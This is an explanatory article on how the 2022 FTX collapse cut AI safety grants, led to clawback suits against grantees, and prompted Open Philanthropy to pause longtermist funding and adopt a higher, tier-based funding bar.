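# The FTX collapse and Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar for AI safety, 2022–2023

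## What FTX paid for in AI safety, and what happened when the money stopped

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019 and that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had said he would give away his whole fortune, and some of what FTX gave before it failed went to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. When FTX failed, researchers and organisations in the field lost grants that its charitable arm had promised them, and some later had to pay back money they had already received. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, paused most new commitments to AI safety and resumed them about two months later with a higher standard for what it would fund.

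FTX's philanthropy and Open Philanthropy both had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who think protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, and who therefore worry about events that could wipe out humanity. Fortune (2022) traced the FTX donors' interest in AI to a belief within the movement that powerful AI could be one of those events but could also help solve many of the world's other problems.

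### The two funders

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, makes most of them. (Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in 2022. Up to then, about 70% of its funding had gone to global health and wellbeing and about 30% to its longtermist portfolio, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community.

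A funder with more applicants than money needs a cut-off. Open Philanthropy's staff call theirs a bar, meaning the lowest expected value for money they will accept in a grant. Suppose a funder wants at least one new researcher in the field for every $200,000 it spends. It will fund a $1 million course that should produce five researchers, but not one that should produce three. If it raises its bar to one researcher per $100,000, it will reject the first course too.

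The Future Fund, which the FTX Foundation launched in late February 2022, worked faster and more loosely. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its staff used that year to test different ways of giving money away, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) described three of them in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*.

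The regranting programme gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, from which they could recommend grants to people they knew or came across. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking. The open call ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. Staff found the remaining grants themselves, and these were by far the largest.

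| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Of these, AI | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The staff-led AI figures come from subtracting the other two rows from the total, and the dollar columns contain some rounding.)

AI had more grants than any other area but only about 15% of the money. Most AI grantees got their funding through regrantors, and many were individuals. Andi Peng got $42,600 for salary and computing costs, Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for research, and more than 20 students, most of them working on AI safety over the summer, got a few thousand dollars each. Among the larger grants, Ought got $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The mathematician Lionel Levine got $1.5 million for alignment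 theory at Cornell, and ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer school for up to 100 students, got up to $490,000.

Beckstead and colleagues at the Future Fund liked regranting best of the three, largely because most of the regrants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. This became a problem in November, because other funders had probably never heard of many of the recipients either.

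According to Kahn, the Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million in grants by 1 September. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese used the fund's grants database to estimate that it awarded about $32 million for AI safety between February and August. That was a large sum for half a year. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023, and the next largest funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, spent about $30 million. But the Future Fund paid out less than it awarded. For example, it pledged $7.5 million to the statistics site Our World in Data, whose trustees turned the money down after making checks and received none of it.

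In December 2022 *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relayed a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was a single investment in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The investment bought shares, which FTX's creditors could later sell. It did not pay for safety research at nonprofits or universities, and Anthropic already had the cash when FTX failed. All the other organisations together account for some $30 million, which is close to McAleese's estimate. Both figures probably come from the same published lists of grants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

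### November 2022

In early November 2022, the news outlet CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money, and it collapsed within days. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

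The Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), though some accounts say they resigned on the Friday. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money. They thought it likely that the fund would fail to honour many grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November.

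Nobody seems to have published a total for the grant money that was promised but never paid. Large grants are often paid in instalments, so a grantee could have planned a year's work around an award and received only part of the money. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, Building a Stronger Future. The first instalment arrived in February 2022, and the foundation put those due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that at least 20 researchers at top universities had Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each, and that grants for university projects totalled more than $13 million.

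Some of the damage came from plans people had made expecting more FTX money. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a web forum where much AI alignment research first appears. It bought a hotel property in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million more turning it into a campus for conferences and researchers. FTX never paid for the campus directly. But Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX staff had urged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and that he therefore never meant the venue to break even.

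### Clawbacks

Grantees who had already received their money worried instead about clawbacks, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the failed company paid out before it collapsed. The estate consists of everything the company still owns. Its managers (for FTX, a new chief executive, John J. Ray III) have to recover money for the creditors, who in this case included FTX's customers. They review the company's past payments, and American bankruptcy law gives them two main ways to undo one.

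One bankruptcy rule lets the estate seek to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest. For FTX that period began on about 11 August 2022, and the lawyer Molly Kovite warned in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* that the estate would probably ask for all or part of anything grantees had received since then.

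The rule on fraudulent transfers reaches back two years, as Forkast explained in an article about FTX's political donations. It covers payments a company made to cheat its creditors. It can also cover honest payments if the company was insolvent and got too little in return, and a gift brings the giver almost nothing a court can measure. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so every grant it paid fell within the two years.

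The estate then writes to the recipient or files a complaint in court, and the recipient can negotiate a settlement or contest the claim. A recipient may have to return the money even if it spent it as the donor wanted. In November 2022 nobody knew which grants the estate would pursue, and Kovite expected the process to take months. So a small research group with FTX money in the bank could either keep paying salaries and risk owing the whole sum later, or freeze the money and stop work.

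The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, had received $1.25 million from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC's staff wrote that the money morally, if perhaps not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. They set it aside, and by 2024 they had returned it to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative costs. ARC could afford to do this because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. Its staff acknowledged that deciding whether to return the money was harder for groups with neither advantage.

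When the FTX estate sued Lightcone, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. The estate wanted about $5 million because it also counted a $1 million deposit that FTX had placed in escrow for a property purchase and that Lightcone had never owned. Lightcone had offered to settle for between $700,000 and $900,000, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer. Habryka had left some of the estate's earlier letters unanswered because every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait, and he came to think that advice was a mistake.

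Lightcone eventually paid back about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers. Habryka says the case took up most of his energy for a year. The original grants were gone, so the repayment had to come from new donations. Jaan Tallinn, who is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a related body called SFC advanced Lightcone $1.7 million towards the settlement. In return, Tallinn expects to withhold half of what the fund's advisers recommend for Lightcone until the withheld amount reaches $1.29 million.

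The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX's estate asked the court for a subpoena after the center declined to account for the money voluntarily. The two sides had spoken by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in October without making progress, according to the filing quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023).

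The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures settled for $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX. Its American arm accounted for $22.5 million of this, according to the court motion cited in *Habryka's quick takes*.

These cases do not fit well with McAleese's reason for leaving later grants out of the overview's $32 million, which is that many donations made after 11 August had to be returned. That date was the start of one legal window, and grants made before it were also at risk. Three of the six transfers listed in the complaint against Lightcone (on 3 March, 8 July and 13 July) came before it, and the payments to the Center for AI Safety that interested the estate began in May. Later grants were not returned automatically either, since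 the estate had to pursue each one and then win or settle. The $32 million is therefore best read as the value of grants awarded up to August. Groups later returned some of that money, and McAleese allows that the fund may never have paid some of it.

A 1998 statute shields some charitable gifts by individuals from clawback, and Habryka would like it to cover gifts from companies and foundations too. Another commenter replied that this would not have helped, because the shield does not apply when the giver intended to defraud creditors. The commenter added that the charity had at least got some good work out of the money, while the victims got nothing, and that a very short reach-back period would tempt the owners of a failing company to give large sums to charities once they knew it was going under. The reply is persuasive about FTX itself, but it barely addresses grantees that acted in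 good faith and had no way to see the fraud.

American grantees faced this threat for two years. The estate's deadline for bringing such suits in US bankruptcy court passed in November 2024, according to Molly Kovite's *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (2025). Grantees the estate had not sued by then should be safe, unless they had signed an agreement to suspend the deadline. A demand letter does not suspend it. Groups abroad may have to wait longer, since New Zealand, for example, allows six years.

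### Emergency money

Open Philanthropy had already said that it would consider FTX's grantees alongside its other opportunities, while pausing most of its longtermist funding. On 16 November it opened a special call for applications from people working in AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building who had not received some or all of the money they were promised. People who wanted to set aside money they had received for FTX's creditors could also apply, as could anyone the collapse had hurt indirectly, such as a group expecting a grant from an FTX grantee. Applicants submitted what they had sent to the Future Fund and did not have to write a new proposal.

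Open Philanthropy's staff would judge each application by the standard they used for their other longtermist programmes, with some allowance for the value of stability and continuity. They expected that standard to rise, and warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications. A project that a regrantor had recommended in May, and that the Future Fund's staff had approved within three days, now had to meet a standard that Open Philanthropy's staff were still working out.

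One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and would let people get on with their work. Staff said they did not expect to offer this, which left each group to judge the risk for itself. Another commenter argued that someone who could sue a penniless student will usually not bother, but will sue if an insurer backs the student, and will then hold out for more money. Open Philanthropy's backing could similarly have made its grantees more attractive targets.

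It is unclear how much Open Philanthropy paid out through the call. Berger lists it among the year's work in community growth without giving a sum, and a reader who asked about the amount under the original post five months later got no answer there. Open Philanthropy refused Habryka's request for money to return to FTX's creditors. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying for Effective Ventures' much larger settlement, but the person who replied to his post said only that Effective Ventures had already secured the funds and would not use new donations.

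Other help included an emergency fund that the group Nonlinear announced on 13 November and a peer support network for people in distress, both listed in the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*. Donors with six-figure sums could add to Open Philanthropy's effort. Stern, who worked on it, explained that they could instead ask to see particular kinds of applications and fund them directly. Lightcone got through 2023 partly on $1 million each from the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, while its budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million.

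## How Open Philanthropy paused its grants and set a higher bar

Open Philanthropy announced its pause on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy with Alexander Berger, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that staff would hold off on most new longtermist commitments until they knew how far to raise the funding bar. He hoped this would take about a month.

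The pause had several exceptions. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and give core grantees enough to avoid costly disruption. Staff could still make urgent grants that looked very likely to clear any new bar, especially small ones. People could keep applying through the existing calls, though staff would leave most new applications until the pause ended. Karnofsky expected that within three months he would fund many of the people he was asking to wait, and he did not expect any immediate change to global health funding.

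### Why the bar had to rise

Karnofsky gave three reasons for raising the bar. FTX's former grantees would now be asking Open Philanthropy for money, so it would have more projects to choose from and could fund only a smaller share of them. Open Philanthropy's own assets had shrunk, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's annual spending on it were also both growing.

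Berger wrote that the assets lost almost half their value over 2022. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that longtermist grantmaking grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, and estimated that the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have had to raise its longtermist bar at some point even if FTX had survived. It had already adjusted its global health bar in mid-2022 because of the stock market.

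When one funder goes bankrupt, others in the same field have reason to become more selective. Suppose two funders each have $100 million for the same field, and together they pay for the best $200 million of projects. If one funder disappears, only $100 million is left for those projects. The surviving funder does the most good by paying for the better half, which means dropping some projects it used to support and taking on some that the other funder had been paying for.

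How far the bar should rise depends on how quickly projects get worse further down the list. Where Berger and his colleagues have no clear data, they assume that returns are logarithmic. If a field's total funding is F, the good it does is k × ln(F), where k is a constant. One more dollar then adds k/F, so halving the funding doubles the value of an extra dollar. This assumption matters a good deal, because if that value fell only with the square root of funding, halving the funding would raise it by about 40%.

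Berger applied this reasoning to the field's expected future funding. Open Philanthropy had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, its estimate of future funding for reducing catastrophic risks fell by more than half, so he expected the value of an extra dollar to more than double. The Future Fund's actual awards were tiny by comparison, so nearly all of the lost money had existed only in forecasts. The higher bar therefore partly corrected a mistake. Berger acknowledged that FTX's huge commitments had made money look abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's bar.

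Readers of Karnofsky's November post disagreed about how Open Philanthropy should treat FTX's grantees. A commenter called Jakob wanted it to spend considerably more over the next year. He argued that it had long complained of a shortage of good projects that were ready to start, and that now there were plenty already vetted and running. He added that letting them fail would discourage people from founding ambitious projects. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had vetted them when money was plentiful, probably against a lower bar, and that some might never find another funder. He preferred grants of about three months to help people in the weaker projects move on.

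Michael Dickens agreed with both of them, and the two views are compatible. The best abandoned projects were better value than the weakest ones Open Philanthropy had been funding, while the worst abandoned ones were no longer worth funding. Another commenter, Denkenberger, argued that if effective altruism was likely to attract more billionaires, funders could justify keeping up the 2022 rate of spending despite the losses.

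### Ranking past grants and setting a budget

The pause ended around the end of December. A month later, Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how staff had settled on the new bar.

They first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, and some grants from FTX's funders. Each team's leader ranked that team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million may help a project much more than the next.

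The rankers were supposed to place one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. This is close to ranking by impact per dollar, but it favours large grants. Someone who could make only one grant might well choose $5 million for an excellent research group over $20,000 for a student whose project offered slightly more impact per dollar. Karnofsky at first preferred this method, but after talking to his colleague Bastian Stern he decided that impact per dollar was the better test. He suspected that most of the rankers had used impact per dollar anyway, since their instructions were vague.

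With the list in hand, staff could take any total budget and see which past grants it would have covered. To find a reasonable budget, they worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky gave only the results, but they match the standard formula for a fixed yearly payment out of invested capital:

s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

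Here, s is yearly spending as a share of the starting capital, r is the yearly return after inflation, and N is the number of years until the money runs out. Karnofsky assumed a return of 5%. For 20 years, (1.05)^−20 is about 0.377, so s is 0.05/0.623, or about 8%. For 50 years, (1.05)^−50 is about 0.087, so s is 0.05/0.913, or about 5.5%. The two rates are fairly close because investment returns pay for most of the spending under the longer plan.

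Karnofsky assumed, conservatively in his view, that longtermist work would end up with 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's total funds. If the total were $10 billion (an invented figure), that would be $3–5 billion.

| Longtermist share | Longtermist capital | Yearly budget over 20 years | Yearly budget over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 billion | $241 million | $164 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | $401 million | $274 million |

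The share affects the budget more than the number of years does. Raising the share from 30% to 50% increases the budget by two-thirds, while shortening the period from 50 years to 20 increases it by a little under half. Since s is a share of capital, losing half the capital halves the budget whatever the time span.

Karnofsky's actual choice was well inside these limits. He wrote that spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in about 20 years. At a 5% return, that implies starting at around 4% of capital a year, which is less than the investments would earn, so the capital would at first have kept growing. He wanted this room because he expected good projects to multiply faster than the available money over the next few years. (Some readers thought even 20 years was far too slow, given how soon very powerful AI might arrive.)

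Finally, staff cut the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out how much they would spend at each possible cutoff. After considering a few options, and with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier-5 grants that didn't take too long to investigate, as long as Open Philanthropy remained free to stop funding at that level later. Karnofsky described the exercise as very messy and planned to improve on it.

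### How much past spending would have passed

About 40% of the money in Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants over the 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed the new bar, but said this did not make the other 45% bad grants. He expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise because so many good projects now had no funder. He also expected to discontinue more grants than usual, while giving recipients time to plan.

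Karnofsky gave no dollar amounts. Haydn Belfield, who commented on the post, searched Open Philanthropy's public records and counted 142 longtermist grants since the beginning of July 2021, worth about $235 million. By Karnofsky's percentages, about $94 million of that would have reached tier 4 or better, $70 million would have landed in tier 5, and a similar amount would have fallen below tier 5. If 55% passed, about $129 million would have been funded and $106 million refused.

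Belfield's rough reading was that a new project now had to be better than the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months. More exactly, it had to beat the bottom 60% of past spending to be sure of funding, and the bottom 30% to have a chance.

These sums are approximate. Ten grants made up more than half of Belfield's total, and the largest, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, made up 17%. Moving that grant up or down a tier could have changed Karnofsky's percentages considerably. Belfield's total was probably also too low, because Open Philanthropy had not yet published a backlog of older grants. Karnofsky gave no separate figure for AI safety or for the FTX grants in the ranking, so outsiders could not tell how many of the projects that lost their funding in November would have met the higher bar.

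### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey, an old country house near Oxford, is the best-documented example of a grant that passed Open Philanthropy's old bar and failed its new one. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) for Effective Ventures to buy, renovate and run the house as a venue for conferences and other events. Staff committed the purchase money in November 2021, when longtermist funders seemed to have more money than they could use and were experimenting with approving ready projects by default. Staff estimated the net cost at only a few million dollars, because Effective Ventures could resell the house.

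Max Daniel, who did most of the work on Open Philanthropy's later evaluation, found that the venue had saved some groups the cost of hiring space, made some events possible, and probably improved others. The running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for these benefits under its new bar, though Daniel wrote that the venue would have "comfortably" passed the bar used before November 2022. Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the venue.

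The bad publicity the purchase attracted complicates the case. Berger regretted not objecting at the time, because people could parody the house as an "effective altruist castle", which harmed many who had nothing to do with it. In *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation*, a discussion of the sale, one commenter doubted because of the publicity that the cost-effectiveness estimate had decided the matter. Daniel replied that publicity was among the top ten considerations but not the top three, and that it counted mainly because some organisations might not want to hold events there. Daniel also admitted that wider worries about reputation might have led to a refusal even if the numbers had looked better. But the higher bar was enough on its own to end the funding.

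Berger did not think it was a mistake in itself to have made a grant that later fell below the bar. He argued that if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected funding halves, it was spending too cautiously before. The estimate of the cost is harder to defend, because Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for £6 million, less than it had paid. That left more than £11 million of the grants unrecovered, although some of this had gone on renovation and running costs.

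### A bar without a number

Daniel could compare Wytham Abbey with the bar because he worked at Open Philanthropy, but outsiders had much less information. Karnofsky used "tier 4 and above" to mean anything that seemed at least as good value for money as the weakest tier 4 grants, and he assumed that grant investigators would know some of those grants well enough to make the comparison.

For global health, by contrast, Open Philanthropy published a figure for its bar. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2023 that it had risen from between 1,100x and 1,200x in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000x, which Berger later described as roughly a doubling. At 2,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a health project must provide one for about every $50 it spends. Staff lowered the bar to about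 1,000x in July 2026, mainly because they expected much more money for global health in future, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). By the same reasoning, the longtermist bar had risen when the Future Fund collapsed and less money was expected.

Karnofsky agreed that numerical estimates would be better in theory. A funder would estimate how much good each grant does per dollar (for longtermists, perhaps how much it reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe), make similar estimates for future grants, and fund anything better than the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try it, but had never trusted the results enough to overrule his less formal judgement. Ranking grants requires less information, because a grantmaker may be confident that a research group is better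 value than a conference without knowing whether it is two or ten times as good.

The drawback became clear when Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times better than before. Karnofsky replied that he had no good answer, and that he and his colleagues had chosen to rank in large part because such estimates were hard to make. Berger's "more than double", a year later, does not really answer Todd's question either, because Berger got it from a forecast of funding and an assumed curve, not by measuring the grants.

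Readers also argued about whether Open Philanthropy should publish the tiers. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, wanted the full list published so that founders could judge whether a project had a chance, other donors could pay for good work that Open Philanthropy had passed over, and critics could challenge its decisions. The commenter had recently criticised another fund for ignoring policy work, which led some donors to look into the area. This was possible only because that fund published its grants and its reasons for them.

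Another commenter, Aleks_K, replied that people would treat a tier as a verdict on a whole organisation, when staff had assessed only one grant, without knowing most of the information behind it. Grantees would also want explanations, which would mean more work for everyone. Belfield thought that Open Philanthropy would have to ask 100 to 120 grantees for permission, and that most would want to see their tier first and perhaps dispute it. Another commenter, Jason, suspected that staff had taken less care with grants far from the cut-off, and suggested treating any tier as possibly one too high or too low.

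Several heads of organisations, including Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Habryka of Lightcone, offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their organisations' tiers. Jonas Vollmer of the Atlas Fellowship made the same offer, then retracted it because he thought readers would misinterpret the tiers. David Manheim thought half a dozen examples would provide at least 90% of the value. Others asked only that Open Philanthropy tell grantees privately where they stood, which Wildeford understood it had not done. Karnofsky answered some other questions under the post in March 2023, but apparently not this one.

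The objections are good reasons not to publish a complete list, but much weaker reasons not to publish a few examples from volunteers. Karnofsky had defined the bar by comparison with particular grants, and applicants who did not know which grants those were could not make the comparison.

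## Whether the higher bar held back AI safety work

Open Philanthropy's staff set the higher bar to fit a budget that would last at least 20 years, and some readers doubted that AI safety work had that much time. When Karnofsky announced the bar in January 2023, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea replied that many people now expected transformative AI sooner, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cirstea asked why Open Philanthropy was not also considering plans to spend at least its AI money within 5 to 10 years. Robi Rahman agreed, arguing that it made no sense to fund alignment research slowly for 50 years if human-level AI was 20 years away. Rahman thought a funder who expected human-level AI soon should spend everything now, or perhaps invest in something that would still be useful after it arrived.

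Shorter plans would have meant much higher spending. At the 5% return that Karnofsky assumed, a funder can spend about 13% of its starting capital each year if the money has to last 10 years, and about 23% if it has to last five. Karnofsky's plan started at roughly 4%, so Cirstea's suggestion amounted to spending three to six times as much.

Michael Dickens objected that the forecasting question Cirstea relied on defined artificial general intelligence too weakly, and that its criteria would probably be met well before anyone built a dangerously powerful system. Cirstea accepted that this was possible but thought other forecasts still pointed to superintelligence soon afterwards.

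Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that even a funder who thought transformative AI would probably arrive well within 20 years might not want to spend everything by then. Extra capital could be very useful in a "crunch time" shortly beforehand, when it would be much clearer what to fund. He gave a 10–25% chance that AI would take longer as another reason to hold some money back. He accepted that faster spending would make sense if the projects below the bar were good enough, but after looking over the ranked list he did not think they were. Tristan Cook, who had built models of how fast to spend, agreed. His models allowed for a late period in which a funder spends much of its remaining capital.

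The crunch-time argument assumes that money can buy useful work quickly when the time comes. A funder can pay for more computing power at short notice, but a research group may need a year or two to find and train good people. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues for spending sooner because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more to them than money in two years.

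Karnofsky's judgement of the ranked list matters more, since short timelines are a poor reason to fund a project that would achieve little. But outsiders could not check his judgement without seeing the list.

### The case for a temporary increase

In a comment on Karnofsky's November 2022 post, Jakob more modestly proposed that Open Philanthropy spend extra for a year to support FTX's former grantees. He argued partly that this would save staff time, because Open Philanthropy could ask the Future Fund's team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and start with those. He also pointed out that the researchers, ideas and vetting were still there and only the money was gone, so an extra dollar should have been unusually productive.

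James Ozden doubted that all of these projects would find new funders. He expected one or two years of recession or slow growth, and thought Open Philanthropy might end up supporting weak projects for three years or more. He would let the worst fifth of FTX's projects close if they were not worth funding, and he thought effective altruists in particular should be able to accept that.

Jakob agreed that the bar should rise somewhat, but added that a funder that expects its bar to be lower in future should lower it now, because otherwise it will refuse a good project this year and fund a worse one next year. By the same logic, a funder that expects its bar to rise should raise it now and save the money. Karnofsky's forecast that good projects would outgrow the available capital was therefore a reason to save, while the prospect of new billionaires was a reason to spend.

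By 2026, the people who had expected new donors seemed closer to right. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a hiring post from Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. In hindsight, Open Philanthropy was probably too careful with its money in 2023, though it is hard to be sure because nobody has published a figure for the longtermist bar in 2022 or 2023.

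### What Open Philanthropy spent

Karnofsky had forecast that longtermist spending would stay flat or rise despite the higher bar. This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose 55% of the old portfolio passes the new bar, and the supply of projects above that bar grows by 50% a year, as Berger estimated it had been doing. After t years, spending is then 0.55 × 1.5^t of its old level, and it is back where it started when

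t = ln(1/0.55) / ln(1.5) ≈ 1.5 years

Counting from January 2023, the recovery would be complete by the middle of 2024. This estimate depends heavily on the share of the old portfolio that passes the higher bar and on the growth rate. If 70% passes, the recovery takes about 11 months, and if only 40% passes, it takes two and a quarter years. Berger also saw early signs that growth was slowing. With growth of 25% a year and 55% passing, the recovery would take 2.7 years. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out some good new candidates that Open Philanthropy gained immediately from FTX's abandoned projects.

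Berger wrote in March 2024 that grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not increased much in 2023. For 2024, Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $198 million, with $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) and $30 million for biosecurity. Belfield counted $235 million over the 18 months before the new bar, or $157 million a year, so spending had apparently risen by about a quarter. However, Belfield's count was incomplete, which makes the increase look larger than it was, and the two totals do not cover exactly the same programmes.

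*Historical EA funding data* (2025) adds up the grants in several funders' public databases. A commenter calculated from it that longtermist grants were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, after inflation. But the databases leave out some grants, and another commenter thought that Open Philanthropy's might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

Funding for AI safety did worse than the portfolio as a whole. According to a commenter on John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), Open Philanthropy spent over $70 million on AI safety in 2022. McAleese puts the 2023 figure at about $46 million. Yearly totals vary widely because a single large grant can cover several years, but a count of technical grants alone also shows a fall.

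*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorts the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, mostly by their names. It counts evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do, separately. Without them, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, an 83% drop over the two years.

The drop was probably smaller than that. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) put Open Philanthropy's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety research at roughly $50 million, including about $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents. That leaves about $25 million for everything else, which is more than twice the projection and 60% below the $62.1 million for 2022. Part of the money had moved from making AI systems safe to measuring what they can do, and the person who made the count worried that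 the measurements would reveal dangerous systems without stopping anyone from building them.

Spending on the same programmes then rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, which expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

| What the total covers | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants | Commenter on Wentworth's post (2022), McAleese (2023) | over $70M | about $46M | – | – | – |
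| Technical AI safety without evaluations | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | $62.1M | $43.4M | $10.8M (projected) | – | – |
| Technical AI safety research | Berger | – | – | about $50M | – | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving | – | – | $168M | $351M | over $1B (expected) |

Comparing figures from different rows gives the wrong growth rate. For example, the two 2024 figures, $50 million and $168 million, differ only because the larger one counts more kinds of work. Coefficient Giving also does not make clear whether its totals include grants for AI governance and policy.

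### Too few staff or too little money

Like a high bar, a shortage of staff to assess proposals can slow a funder's spending, and there is good evidence that Open Philanthropy had such a shortage. According to Berger, the number of programme staff only doubled while longtermist grantmaking grew sevenfold, so by 2022 each person was handling about three and a half times as much money. Berger thought this had left Open Philanthropy unable to take up all the opportunities that appeared once AI risk became a mainstream topic.

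The shortage was worst in technical research. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who ran the technical research programme, wrote that all of Open Philanthropy's AI teams were understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible grant (Skoglund and Jona, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, 2023). Cotra was the only person there whose main job was funding technical research. She had started making grants in November 2022 and spent her first few months on applicants affected by FTX. She had also put off an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. By October Open Philanthropy was hiring for more than 20 roles on catastrophic risks (Cotra, *New roles on my team*, 2023).

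Open Philanthropy's recruiters used an example to explain the value of grant investigators in *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles*. Suppose a $200,000 grant looks only just good enough to fund, and an investigator correctly finds that it would achieve almost nothing. Stopping the grant does as much good as giving the funder another $200,000.

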